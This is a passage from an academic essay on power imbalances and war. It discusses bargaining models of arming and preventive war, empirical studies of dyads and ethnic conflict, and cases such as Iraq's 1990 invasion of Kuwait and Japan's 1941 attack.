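The other remedy is to arm. In the first row of the table, the poor state puts everything it has into the war, while the rich state puts in about a quarter of its wealth. The poor state's share of the war effort is therefore larger than its share of the wealth. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called a similar result the "paradox of power". In his model, as Beviá and Corchón describe it, poor contenders often improve their position relative to rich ones. The rich state in the table is still stronger, since it puts in twice as much as the poor state and wins two-thirds of the time.

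Both results assume that a state can turn wealth into force as soon as it needs to. In practice, training officers and pilots takes years, a small population limits the size of an army, and some rulers fear that a strong army would overthrow them. Suppose the rich state in the first row could put only 0.05 into the war before it ended. The poor state's chance of winning would rise from 0.32 to 0.67, and the payment needed to keep the peace from 0.15 to 0.50. The rich state would still do better to pay than to fight, but few governments would give up that much to prevent an attack that might never come.

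A state can avoid this delay by arming in advance. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two states that choose their arms at the same time in each period, see each other's choice, and then decide whether to attack. When the cost of war is intermediate, the states can almost never settle into permanent peace. If both kept enough arms to ensure peace, either could save money by arming slightly less, because such a small advantage wouldn't tempt the other to attack. The states therefore have to vary their arms, sometimes arming lightly and risking attack, sometimes heavily enough to attack a weak rival, and sometimes just enough to deter a heavily armed one. War breaks out when a heavily armed state faces a lightly armed one.

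If war costs very little, even evenly matched states attack each other, because a war now would permanently end the expense of arming. War can therefore break out at parity without a misjudgment or a shift in power.

Jackson and Morelli contrast their result with an earlier model of Powell's, in which the states take turns to arm and peace lasts. In Powell's model, each state knows that its rival will see what it has done and can respond. A rich state's ability to protect itself by arming therefore depends heavily on seeing a rival's build-up in time to match it. Without that warning, it has to pay for a large army all the time or accept some risk.

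### Quick and slow victories

In Herrera and colleagues' two-period model, the risk of war depends heavily on whether the first campaign settles the war. The winner of a decisive war has everything in both periods, while the winner of an indecisive one only gains some military and political power before the second period. The table gives the risk of war in the first period when the states can't bargain and the cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It assumes that an indecisive war moves each kind of power halfway towards the largest shift the model allows.

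| Challenger's military strength | Its share in peacetime | Risk if war is always decisive | Risk if the first war is never decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 |

In the one-period version, the risk equaled the mismatch, which is 0.3 in the third and fourth rows. When the states look ahead, the risk rises to 0.56 if war is decisive, because the challenger fights once and benefits from the winnings twice. If the first war can't be decisive, the mismatch matters much less. In the second row, there is some risk even without a mismatch, because the stronger state can expect a war to increase its political power.

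The last row shows a rich state facing a much stronger rival. War is certain if the rival can win at once, but has a probability of only 0.12 if it can't. A rich state might therefore be much safer with defences that prevent a quick defeat, such as fortifications, trained reserves or difficult terrain, even if it never matches its rival's strength.

### Evidence from neighbouring states

Herrera and colleagues studied 325 pairs of neighbouring states from 1960 to 2011. They measured the mismatch between military and economic power as the difference between a state's share of the pair's troops and its share of the pair's GDP. The outcome they studied was the start of a militarized dispute, which may fall short of war.

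The odds of a new dispute were about 9 times as high with the largest possible mismatch as with none, or 8 to 12 times as high depending on the control variables. Real pairs of states seldom have a mismatch that large. A more ordinary mismatch of 0.3 would roughly double the odds, raising the chance of a dispute in a given year from about 5% to about 9%.

The estimate is large and fairly stable, but Herrera and colleagues present it only as an illustrative correlation. A state that expects a fight will recruit more soldiers, which increases its measured mismatch before the dispute begins. The measure is also high for any poor country with a large army, whether or not it wants anything its neighbour has. The state with more troops may also not be the stronger one. North Korea has far more soldiers than South Korea, but much older weapons.

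GDP is also a weak stand-in for a state's share of what is in dispute. A mismatch of 0.3 could mean that the challenger has 80% of the troops and half the GDP, or 40% of the troops and a tenth of the GDP. In the second case, the richer state is also the stronger one. The result supports the idea that mismatch is dangerous, but doesn't show whether the danger is greatest when the richer state is weaker.

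### Evidence from ethnic groups

Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, measured power more carefully, but they studied conflicts between governments and ethnic groups, in 44 countries in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012. To estimate a group's military power, they trained a machine-learning model on past conflicts to predict the group's chance of beating its government. The data seldom recorded who won, so they treated the side with fewer deaths relative to its population as the winner. This rule agreed with another data set about 77% of the time.

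They measured political power with an expert ranking that runs from groups that face discrimination to groups that rule alone. In 14 African countries, they also counted cabinet seats. They called a group mismatched if it was in the top quarter for military power but the bottom half for political power, or in the bottom quarter for military power but the top half for political power.

In an average year, about 11% of the groups were fighting their government. A mismatch between a group's political power and its strength raised the chance of fighting by 4 to 7 percentage points, which Morelli and colleagues summarize as an increase of 30% to 50%. When they followed the same groups over time, only those with too little political power for their strength became more likely to fight, by about 8 percentage points. This agrees with the models, in which the strong but deprived side attacks.

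They also examined 30 cases in which a group lost political power. Ten of these groups fought the government within five years. The groups that fought had a median 0.55 chance of winning, compared with 0.24 for those that did not, although both had lost about the same amount of political power. Exclusion seems much more likely to lead to war when the excluded group is strong.

The shape of the relationship fits Powell's formula less well. Small mismatches did not affect the risk of war, and the risk grew faster as the mismatch increased. A minimum cost of war would explain the first result but not the second, because in Powell's formula the risk levels off as the mismatch grows.

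Morelli and colleagues call their work descriptive because groups may grow stronger by fighting or preparing to fight, but they find that mismatch tends to rise in the three years before a group's first conflict. In *Ethno-Nationalist Dyads and Civil War*, Cederman et al. used separate worldwide data for 1951 to 2005 and found that the larger an excluded group was relative to the groups in power, the more likely it was to fight.

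These findings only partly support a claim about states. Ethnic groups and governments compete for control of one state, and the effect of mismatch was strongest in conflicts over the central government and weaker in conflicts over territory, which are more like wars between states. Most of the groups were also much weaker than their governments. Their median chance of winning was 0.18, and only about a tenth of the observations reached 0.50. The study therefore mainly covers weak groups with even less political power than their strength would suggest, and it includes few challengers stronger than the side that holds the wealth.

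### Iraq and Kuwait in 1990

Kuwait was a rich but weaker state in 1990. It had about 2 million people and perhaps 20,000 soldiers, while Iraq had some 18 million people and an army of around a million. If the prize was the two countries' oil reserves, Kuwait held nearly half of them but had almost no chance of winning a war on its own.

Iraq ended its war with Iran in 1988 with enormous debts, some of them to Kuwait. Its ruler, Saddam Hussein, wanted Kuwait to cancel its loans, pay billions more and pump less oil, since overproduction was keeping the price down. Kuwait agreed in July 1990 to limit its output but resisted the other demands. Iraqi and Kuwaiti officials met in Jeddah at the end of the month, and accounts differ on what Kuwait offered there. Iraq invaded on 2 August and controlled the country within about two days.

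Several of these mechanisms seem to have contributed to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Many governments, apparently including Kuwait's, thought the Iraqi troops on the border were a bluff, so Kuwait had little reason to offer everything Iraq asked for. Kuwait's earlier loans had helped Iraq keep fighting Iran with the army that later invaded Kuwait. Kuwait's population was too small to field an army to match Iraq's, however much it spent, and the invasion was over before its wealth could make any difference. Oil fields are also easy for a conqueror to exploit. Saddam controlled Iraq's revenues and answered to no voters, so he may have been a biased leader in Jackson and Morelli's sense.

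But the mismatch can't explain why Iraq invaded in 1990 and not earlier. Iraq had been far stronger than Kuwait since Kuwait became independent in 1961. Iraq claimed Kuwait that year, but Britain sent troops and Iraq did not invade. By 1990 the British guarantee had lapsed and Iraq was short of money. These changes explain the timing better than the balance of power does.

The invasion was a disaster for Iraq as well. Iraq was much stronger than Kuwait alone, but much weaker than the US-led coalition that fought for Kuwait and drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991.

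### Rich states at peace with stronger neighbours

Luxembourg is far richer per person than Germany or France and could not defend itself against either. Norway is richer per person than Russia, and Singapore is richer than Malaysia and Indonesia. None of these pairs is at war. If being rich and weak were usually enough to get a state attacked, such pairs should have fought many more wars than they have.

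One reason is that most of these countries are rich per person but small. Luxembourg's economy is about a fiftieth the size of Germany's, so even a free and complete conquest would add only 2% to Germany's output. The models compare each state's share of a common prize, and by that measure Luxembourg isn't rich. Kuwait was unusual because its oil was worth about as much as its attacker's.

The models also tend to assume that the winner takes everything, but in Jackson and Morelli's 2006 model the winner takes only a fraction of the loser's wealth. Suppose a state has an even chance of beating a neighbour four times as rich, and war costs each side a fifth of its wealth. An unbiased leader of the poorer state will want war only if the winner can capture more than about 13% of the loser's wealth. A winner could probably capture that much if the wealth were in oil fields, but might not if it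 were in a financial centre. Some scholars, however, think modern economies are worth conquering and point to how much Nazi Germany extracted from the countries it occupied.

Location and alliances also affect whether a rich but weaker state is attacked. Germany invaded Luxembourg in 1914 and again in 1940, both times on its way to attack France, so Luxembourg's location mattered more than its wealth. Since 1949 Luxembourg and Norway have belonged to NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Singapore has relied more on its own conscript army and large defence budget than on alliances.

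States can also limit each other's power through shared institutions. *Bargaining over power* gives the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany, Luxembourg and three other states put industries essential for making weapons under joint control. Joint control of this kind makes it harder for one member to arm against the others and gives each member a share of the benefits that a war would destroy.

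Defenders of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that Luxembourg isn't weaker than its neighbours once its allies are included, but analysts would then have to decide which allies count before they know whether a war occurred. Saddam apparently didn't expect a large American army to fight for Kuwait. An analyst who counted the United States on Kuwait's side in July 1990 would have classed Iraq as the weaker party and wrongly predicted peace.

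## War to forestall a loss of power

A large gap in power can last for decades without a war, as it did between Iraq and Kuwait. Governments also consider how the gap is likely to change. A state that expects to lose power relative to its rival has a reason to fight before that happens, whether it is now stronger, weaker or equally strong.

A preventive war is one that a state starts to forestall a loss of power. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes it from a preemptive war, in which a state sees no choice but to strike. A state that starts a preventive war wants to fight soon to avoid fighting later in worse conditions. Levy adds that its rival need not be about to overtake it, because even a limited loss of power weakens its bargaining position. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive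 war.

### A promise that the rising state cannot keep

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 every year. If they fight, the winner takes the prize permanently, and the war reduces each side's yearly payoff by 0.1 from then on. Each state values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the whole prize permanently is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6. From next year its chance will be 0.5, and both sides know this.

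The declining state expects a war now to bring it 0.5 a year, or 5 in total. The rising state would be willing to match that, because giving its rival half the prize every year would leave it with a half worth 5, while a war would bring it only 3. But next year the declining state could expect only 0.4 a year from a war, so the rising state could then cut its rival's share to 0.4 without provoking an attack. The most the rising state can offer now is the whole prize for one year. The declining state would then get 1 this year and 3.6 from all later years, a total of 4.6, which is less than the 5 it expects from war. So it attacks, although a lasting equal split would have been at least as good for both states.

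This is the commitment problem in its simplest form. Neither state in the example misjudges the odds or the other side's motives, so Blainey's explanation of war doesn't apply. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack.

The general condition follows from the same comparison. Let the declining state win with probability p now and p − Δ later, let c be the yearly cost of war, and let δ be the value of next year's gains relative to this year's. Fighting now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ). Peace is worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ), because the rising state makes all the offers and will later concede only what a war would bring. The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more, which simplifies to:

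δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c

The left side is the present value of the power the declining state will lose. The right side is the most the rising state can offer its rival this year beyond what the rival could get by fighting. With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the condition becomes 9Δ > 0.5, so a loss of more than about 0.056 is enough to cause a war, such as a fall in the chance of winning from 60% to 54%.

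Fearon's condition is the same, except that it treats the cost of war as a single loss rather than a yearly one. A cost of 0.1 a year is equivalent to a single loss worth one year of the prize. In the next table, δ and c stay the same and the declining state's present strength varies.

| Declining state's chance of winning now | Smallest loss that causes war |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.044 |
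| 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 0.3 | 0.089 |

The strongest states are the most easily provoked, because a state that already expects 0.8 a year from war gains little from a year of owning the whole prize. Parity gives no special protection. Only a state whose chance of winning is 0.2 or less is never tempted to attack, since a year of owning the whole prize would be worth at least as much to it as a war.

The condition for war doesn't depend on the declining state's present share of the prize. In the models of Powell and of Herrera and colleagues that hold power fixed, a state whose share matches its power has no reason to attack. A state that expects to lose power may have a reason even when its share matches its current power, and a generous division today won't remove that reason.

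If the loss is 0.05, just below the threshold, the rising state has to give up 95% of the prize for a year to prevent war. Few governments would do that for a rival they were about to outgrow, so in practice a smaller loss might be enough to cause war.

### Costs, and the deal after the shift

The threshold rises if war is more destructive, and rises much further if the declining state can expect good treatment later. Avoiding war saves the two states a combined 0.2 a year, all of which the rising state has kept so far.

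| Change to the example | Smallest loss that causes war |
|---|---|
| None | 0.056 |
| War costs each side 0.2 a year instead of 0.1 | 0.067 |
| After the shift, the states share the savings from peace equally | 0.156 |
| After the shift, the declining state gets all the savings | 0.256 |

Doubling the cost of war has little effect on whether a declining state goes to war, because it makes the state less willing to fight now but also means it will have to accept worse terms later. The prospect of a fair deal after the decline makes the state less willing to fight without worsening those later terms. This may partly explain why Britain let the United States overtake it. If British leaders expected tolerable treatment from a stronger America, they could accept a loss of power to it that they would have resisted if the rising state had been Germany.

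The last figure in the table reflects a more general result. According to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), war breaks out regardless of which state makes the offers if the amount the rising state could secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is what remains of the prize after each state has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, the prize is worth 10 and the states could secure 5 and 3 by force, so the surplus is 2. The rising state's gain exceeds this surplus when its rival loses more than 0.256. For a loss between 0.056 and 0.256, the outcome depends on which state has the stronger bargaining position in later negotiations.

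The problem is worse when states are patient. If they valued next year only half as much as this year, the threshold in the original example would be 0.5 instead of 0.056, because a state that cares little about the future won't fight to protect it.

A rising state has a few ways to avoid the war. In the example, with a loss of 0.1, it needs to pay 1.4 this year and has only 1, so it could borrow the rest. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, cite a proof that access to capital markets can solve the commitment problem. The rising state could also give away part of its new strength. Under the old European custom of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce their reason to attack.

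Liu and Wen add a stranger remedy, keeping trade barriers in place. Their model is mainly about trade wars, which the declining state has less reason to start when barriers shrink the market at stake. Suppose barriers halve the value of the prize, and a trade war would make them permanent. The declining state would then expect only 2 from fighting, but at least 3.6 from waiting until its rival opened the market. Liu and Wen think China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 removed such a restraint and led to the American trade war of 2018. The seventeen-year delay makes this hard to verify.

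### One mechanism in several kinds of war

Powell's condition also covers first-strike advantages and concessions that strengthen a rival, which Fearon had treated as separate problems. A state that negotiates instead of striking first gives its rival the advantage, so waiting weakens it.

In Fearon's model of bargaining over strategic territory, even a small jump in power can cause war between patient states. Powell traces this to the assumption that war causes a one-time loss, which matters little to patient states. If war instead permanently destroys a fifth of the prize, a concession is certain to cause war only if it raises the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, which few rivers or hills would do.

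Powell also uses the commitment problem to criticize the view that war results from misjudging the other side. In such models, including Powell's own from 1996, a satisfied state would always concede enough to avoid war if it knew how much was enough. Britain's behavior in the 1930s doesn't fit these models. It made concessions to Hitler while unsure of his aims, and became readier to fight as it grew surer of them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate a Germany that wanted to annex land in the east. A satisfied state may therefore know what concessions its rival would accept and still refuse to make them, if it believes that the rival will come back stronger and ask for more.

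Fearon applies the argument to Germany's fear of a rising Russia in 1914. Russia might have avoided a war by promising to restrain itself in the Balkans, where its policy threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. But once Russia was stronger, it would have had strong reason to pursue a bolder policy there, and Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate it. The promise would therefore not have been credible, so nobody proposed it. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped in July that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore concludes only that the fear of decline, combined with misjudgments about what others would do, made Germany much more willing to risk war.

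Powell adds that a state may fight to end the expense of arming, as in Jackson and Morelli's model. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". The United States did not start such a war, and the letter shows only that a cautious leader took this reasoning seriously.

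### Slow shifts and hidden ones

Powell's condition concerns the change in power from one period to the next, but Krainin (2015) shows that a relatively slow shift, such as one caused by gradual economic growth, can also lead to preventive war if it persists. The war may come only after a delay. This makes the bargaining models more relevant to the long rises and declines that power transition theorists study.

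The example can be extended to show both effects. A single loss has to exceed 0.256 to cause war whoever makes the offers, but two yearly losses of 0.16 are also enough, as are five of 0.11. After those five losses the declining state would have a 5% chance of winning, and not even five years of owning the whole prize would make up for that. If instead a single loss of 0.1 is due in four years and the rising state makes all the offers, it can keep the peace for a while by conceding half the prize each year, but the declining state attacks in the last year before the loss.

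Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms, and they doubt that economic growth is the usual source of danger. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* illustrates the difference. In the 1980s Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States, but neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated them as threats. Iran has not been rising economically relative to the United States, but a decision to build nuclear weapons would greatly strengthen its position.

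States choose whether to arm, and Debs and Monteiro find that if everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace lasts. In the running example, the rising state gets 5 if it leaves the balance alone and 3 if it provokes a war, so it has no reason to arm openly. But if it could secretly take 0.2 from its rival's chance of winning, it would get 6.8, leaving aside the cost of the weapons. Its rival knows this. If the rival thinks there is a 28% chance that a secret programme exists, its expected loss reaches 0.056 and an attack is worthwhile. At that level of suspicion, most attacks would hit a state that wasn't arming.

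Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq was much weaker than the United States and wasn't catching up, so neither parity nor economic growth can explain the attack. The American government said it feared hidden weapons programmes. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The case fits the theory well if that fear was sincere and decisive, but the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, and historians still disagree about how much those reasons mattered.

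Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift. The two results are compatible. A government that sees a rival grow fast for a few years may reasonably think that the growth won't last, and so expect to lose less power than the trend suggests. But past trends can't reassure a government in this way if it suspects a secret weapons programme, because it would expect such a programme to produce no visible change.

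The role of expectations also makes the theory hard to test. As *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, researchers need to measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, but most data sets record only the balance itself.

### Why the follower might attack: Japan in 1941

In most versions of the argument, the leading state attacks the one that is catching up, but Japan was the one catching up when it attacked the United States and Britain in December 1941. In *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) find that growth can weaken a country in war by making it more dependent on imports, and that such a country may attack the leader if the leader could blockade it.

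Their model has an industrial leader, a follower that is still industrializing, and a third country that exports raw materials. An army needs both industry and raw materials. As the follower industrializes, its factories need more materials than it produces at home. In peacetime it can buy them, but in a war with a leader that controls the seas it has only its own. Its chance of winning then depends on the square root of two things multiplied together: its industry relative to the leader's, and its domestic raw materials relative to the prize. Here is an illustration with assumed starting values:

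| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's industry relative to the leader's | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Follower's domestic raw materials relative to the prize (before = 100) | 100 | 70 |
| Follower's chance of winning if the leader can't blockade it | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Follower's chance of winning if the leader can | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Growth that would strengthen the follower without a blockade weakens it under one. The follower is then in military decline even though its economy is catching up. Delay also makes a war more damaging to the follower, because a blockade would do more harm to an economy that relied more on imports. The leader can't solve the problem by promising a larger share of the prize, since it could take that share back later. It also can't bargain away part of its naval supremacy, because in the model a navy is either dominant or it isn't.

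Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japan's assets, and oil sales soon stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan had perhaps two years of oil in stock. Congress had also voted in 1940 for a huge expansion of the American fleet, and Japanese planners expected their own navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. If Japan fought at once, it could hope to seize the oil of the East Indies and then negotiate from a stronger position.

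Under the preventive-war condition, attacking could make sense even for a state that expected to lose. Suppose Japan's chance of winning was 0.3 in December 1941 and would soon fall to 0.1. The loss of 0.2 is more than twice the threshold of 0.089, so with these numbers Japan would attack even if its rivals conceded everything for a year. Instead, they were demanding that it leave China and Indochina. Japan could have regained its oil supply by agreeing, but it would still have depended on American goodwill, and Washington couldn't bind itself to make no further demands.

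The calculation works only if Japan's leaders expected fairly small losses from war. If they had expected yearly losses of 0.3 instead of 0.1, they would have had nothing to gain by fighting, and the actual war was far worse than that. Besides import dependence, Bonfatti and O'Rourke mention honour, racial prejudice and overconfidence as influences on leaders in the wars they discuss. They also admit that wars of this kind are too rare for a statistical test.

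Their model also assumes that the leader cuts off trade only in wartime, whereas Japan lost its oil while still at peace with the United States. An earlier argument by Dale Copeland, which Bonfatti and O'Rourke describe as close to theirs, may fit Japan better. Copeland argues that states dependent on trade may go to war when they expect that trade to shrink. By either account, Japan attacked because it expected to grow weaker, and American planners who looked only at the size of the gap in power would have thought an attack irrational.

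### Growth prospects in the laboratory

If fear of the future causes wars, good economic prospects might prevent them. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, tested this with a game in which pairs of players divided a sum of money over 21 rounds. One player represented a rising power, whose strength grew from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.03. The other represented an established power, whose strength fell from 0.8 to 0.2. In each round, both players chose whether to keep the status quo of an equal split or challenge it. A challenge destroyed part of the money, imposed an extra cost on the challenger, and split the rest between the players according to their strength.

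The sum stayed at 20,000 tokens for some pairs, fell from 30,000 to 10,000 for others, and rose from 10,000 to 30,000 for the rest. Players who cared only about money should have behaved the same way in all three versions. The established power should have challenged in the first eight rounds and the rising power in the last eight. Neither should have challenged in the five rounds between, when their strengths were nearly equal.

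Players fought most when the sum was shrinking and least when it was growing. Conflict was significantly rarer than the theory predicted only when the sum was growing. The rising power challenged more often than predicted when the sum was constant or shrinking. The established power challenged less often than predicted in every version, but the difference was significant only when the sum was growing. A pair's first moves strongly influenced what followed.

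Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to reluctance to challenge and to reciprocity. The established power is strongest in the early rounds, but with growth there is little to seize then, so even mild reluctance is enough to hold it back. The rising power later reciprocates by not challenging. This explanation is plausible, but it means the result may depend on how much was at stake when the established power was strong, rather than on optimism about the future.

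The experiment also lacks a commitment problem, because a challenge affects only one round and no player can lock in a gain before losing strength. When a war can lock in such a gain, growth should make preventive war more likely. If the prize in the earlier example grew by 5% a year, the future would be worth more relative to anything the rising state could concede now, and the threshold would fall from 0.056 to 0.029. This fits an experiment by Dustin Tingley, cited by Jiang and colleagues, which found that a longer future can make commitment problems worse when bargaining strength is shifting.

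In a survey of 813 Americans that accompanied the new experiment, respondents thought conflict between the United States and China was more likely after reading about a global slowdown than after reading about global growth. This is evidence of what the public believes, but it doesn't show how governments would behave.

### A gap and a changing gap

When a gap in power is fixed, the danger comes from a strong state holding less than its strength would bring it, and a large enough concession removes that danger. An expected change in power can be dangerous even if both states hold exactly what their strength would bring them, and there may be no concession large enough today to prevent war. It helps to slow the change, make it visible, or give the declining state some assurance about how its rival will treat it afterwards.

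The two dangers also affect different pairs of states. In Powell's 1996 model, a state with nine-tenths of the power and nine-tenths of the wealth faces no risk of war. But with the numbers used here, it would attack to avoid losing a little over 2 percentage points of its chance of winning. If it instead lets its power decline until it has a 20% chance of winning and still has nine-tenths of the wealth, it no longer has a preventive motive, but its rival has much to gain by attacking it. The second part of the hypothesis describes this later stage. A state that foresees this stage may start a war while it is still the stronger side. A researcher who recorded only the balance of power in the year of the attack would count that war as evidence that preponderance is dangerous.

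## What two centuries of data on pairs of states show

Most large studies of power and war record little more than the balance of power in each year. But unlike collections of great-power transitions, they cover nearly every pair of states, including the many that never fought, so they are the best source for studying whether equal power and peace are generally related.

### How a dyad-year study works

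Williams's textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* shows how to build and analyse such a data set, which has one row for every pair of states in every year. Today's 195 states form 18,915 pairs, so one recent year adds that many rows, or twice as many if each state gets its own row as a possible attacker. Researchers add columns for the two states' power and for other things that affect the chance of fighting, such as the distance between their capitals.

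A logistic regression then estimates how much each column multiplies the odds of a conflict when the others stay the same. The odds of a rare event are almost the same as its probability. The rows are not independent, because France and Germany in 1913 were much the same pair as in 1912. Williams therefore adds a column for the years since the pair last fought and calculates margins of error that allow for similar rows from the same pair.

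In Williams's regression on who starts armed confrontations, being neighbours multiplies the odds that one state starts a confrontation with the other by about 23. Having a major power in the pair multiplies those odds by 3, and being ten times as strong as the other state multiplies them by only 1.2. The table applies these estimates to two neighbours that are not major powers, have capitals 1,000 km apart, and have been at peace for 20 years.

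| Power of state A relative to B | Yearly chance that A starts a confrontation | Yearly chance that B does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| 10 times | 0.49% | 0.33% | 0.82% |
| 100 times | 0.59% | 0.27% | 0.86% |

The total in the last column is lowest at parity because of the method, whatever the data. In a regression of this form, an advantage that multiplies one state's odds divides the other's by the same amount. The column is therefore not evidence that parity is safest. The regression can show which state tends to start fights, but testing whether unequal pairs fight less often requires one row for each pair. In Williams's version with one row per pair, unequal pairs had fewer confrontations.

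### Five ways to measure power

The Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC) comes from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2022. A state's score is the unweighted average of its shares of the world total on six measures, so steel production counts as much as military spending.

The compilers warn that data quality varies greatly between states and years. An earlier version of the data gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correcting that one entry cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

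Other measures start from the economy. The political scientist Michael Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head, reasoning that a large, poor country spends most of its output feeding and governing its own people. *Surplus domestic product*, which Williams attributes to Anders, Fariss and Markowitz, corrects for the same problem by subtracting from GDP the cost of keeping the population at bare subsistence.

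Souva (2023) argues in *Material military power* that the usual measures capture latent power, meaning resources that a state might turn into force, and give too little weight to weapons. Souva's alternative measure covers 1865 to 2019 and counts mainly major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. It should be better than the usual measures at predicting who would win a war fought now, but worse if the war lasted long enough for both sides to build new armies.

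Carroll and Kenkel used past disputes to train a machine-learning model that learns how much weight to give each CINC component. They found that the resulting scores predict how disputes end far better than the standard ratio of CINC scores, which is barely better than random guessing. This affects every study that uses the ratio, because random errors in measuring power make its estimated effect look smaller than it is. But the model may be less accurate for the many pairs of states that never had a dispute, because states choose their disputes, and a weak state is more likely to enter one if it has some hidden advantage.

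Williams finds that the various measures are strongly correlated, and that the choice between them seldom makes a massive difference. This finding covers all pairs of states in the world, most of which are very unequal by any measure. It is less reassuring near parity, where a modest disagreement between measures decides which state is ahead, as with the United States and China in 2012. The figures below are approximate, use market exchange rates and assume that subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year.

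| Measure | United States | China | US share of the pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| GDP | $16.3 trillion | $8.5 trillion | 0.66 |
| Surplus domestic product | $16.0 trillion | $7.2 trillion | 0.69 |
| GDP × GDP per head (China = 1) | 16 | 1 | 0.94 |

China leads on CINC largely because it made nearly half the world's steel, while the United States made about 6%. Steel accounts for almost seven of the eight percentage points between their scores. The United States would be well ahead on a count of weapons, since it had around ten large aircraft carriers and nearly 5,000 nuclear warheads, compared with China's one carrier and about 250 warheads.

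If the US share of the total represents its chance of winning, the hypothesis makes a different prediction under each measure of power. By CINC, the United States was a rich state facing a stronger rival, which is the dangerous case. By GDP it was moderately stronger than its rival, and by GDP times GDP per head it was overwhelmingly stronger.

### Early results and Bremer's dangerous dyads

Some of the contradictory findings that Powell lists come from studies of different things. Moul studied whether serious disputes among European great powers escalated to war from 1815 to 1939, and found preponderance safer. Siverson and Tennefoss also studied escalation, but from 1815 to 1965 and with attention to alliances, and found equality safer. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey studied how evenly capabilities were spread among all the major powers at once, and found equality safer in the nineteenth century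 and preponderance safer in the twentieth. An even spread among five powers can still include large gaps between some of them, so their result needn't apply to pairs.

Mansfield found that war was least likely both when power was evenly distributed and when one side had a preponderance, and most likely somewhere in between. This agrees with the first part of the hypothesis, that equality is relatively safe. But it implies that a very large advantage is also safe, which conflicts with the second part whenever the richer state is the weaker one. Mansfield too measured the concentration of capabilities across the system, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

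*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer, 1992) examined how seven characteristics of pairs of states were related to the start of wars, using all pairs from 1816 to 1965. Taken one at a time, the characteristics were generally related to war in the way earlier writers had expected. War was more likely between states that were close together, about equal in power, major powers, allied, undemocratic, economically advanced or highly militarized.

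Some of these results changed when Bremer considered all seven factors together. War was more likely between states that were not allied, and in pairs without an advanced economy. The result for alliances reversed because states tend to ally with countries nearby, which are also the ones they fight. Alliances therefore appear to make war more likely unless researchers compare allied neighbours with neighbours that are not allied.

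Bremer found that the marks of a war-prone pair were, in descending order of importance, a common border, no alliance, no advanced economy, no democracy, no overwhelming advantage in power, and the presence of a major power. Relative power ranked fifth of the six. The result implies that a huge advantage makes war less likely, but not that exact equality is more dangerous than a moderate advantage.

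The finding on advanced economies is a small problem for the second part of the hypothesis, since wealth seemed to go with peace. But the hypothesis concerns only rich states facing stronger rivals, and Bremer's variable combines those pairs with pairs of two rich states and pairs of a rich, strong state and a poor, weak one.

Later researchers worried that Bremer's statistics did not account for the similarity between one year and the next. Buhaug (2005), in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited*, repeated the analysis with updated data and three kinds of model that account for it. The results were broadly similar, except that the effect of democracy depended on how Buhaug measured it. So the choice of statistical model doesn't seem to explain Bremer's finding about preponderance, though all of these models could still be biased by something they leave out.

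### Differences between pairs and changes within them

In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett studied militarized disputes from 1885 to 1992. They focused on democracy, trade and international organizations, but also found that disputes were less likely when one state was much more powerful than the other. Much of the modern evidence that preponderance is associated with peace comes from comparisons of this kind.

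In a footnote to the same article, Oneal and Russett report nearly the opposite result. They reran the analysis with *fixed effects*, which compare each pair only with itself in other years and so remove the influence of anything about the pair that never changes, such as its geography or an old grudge. In this version, disputes were more likely when the gap in power was larger.

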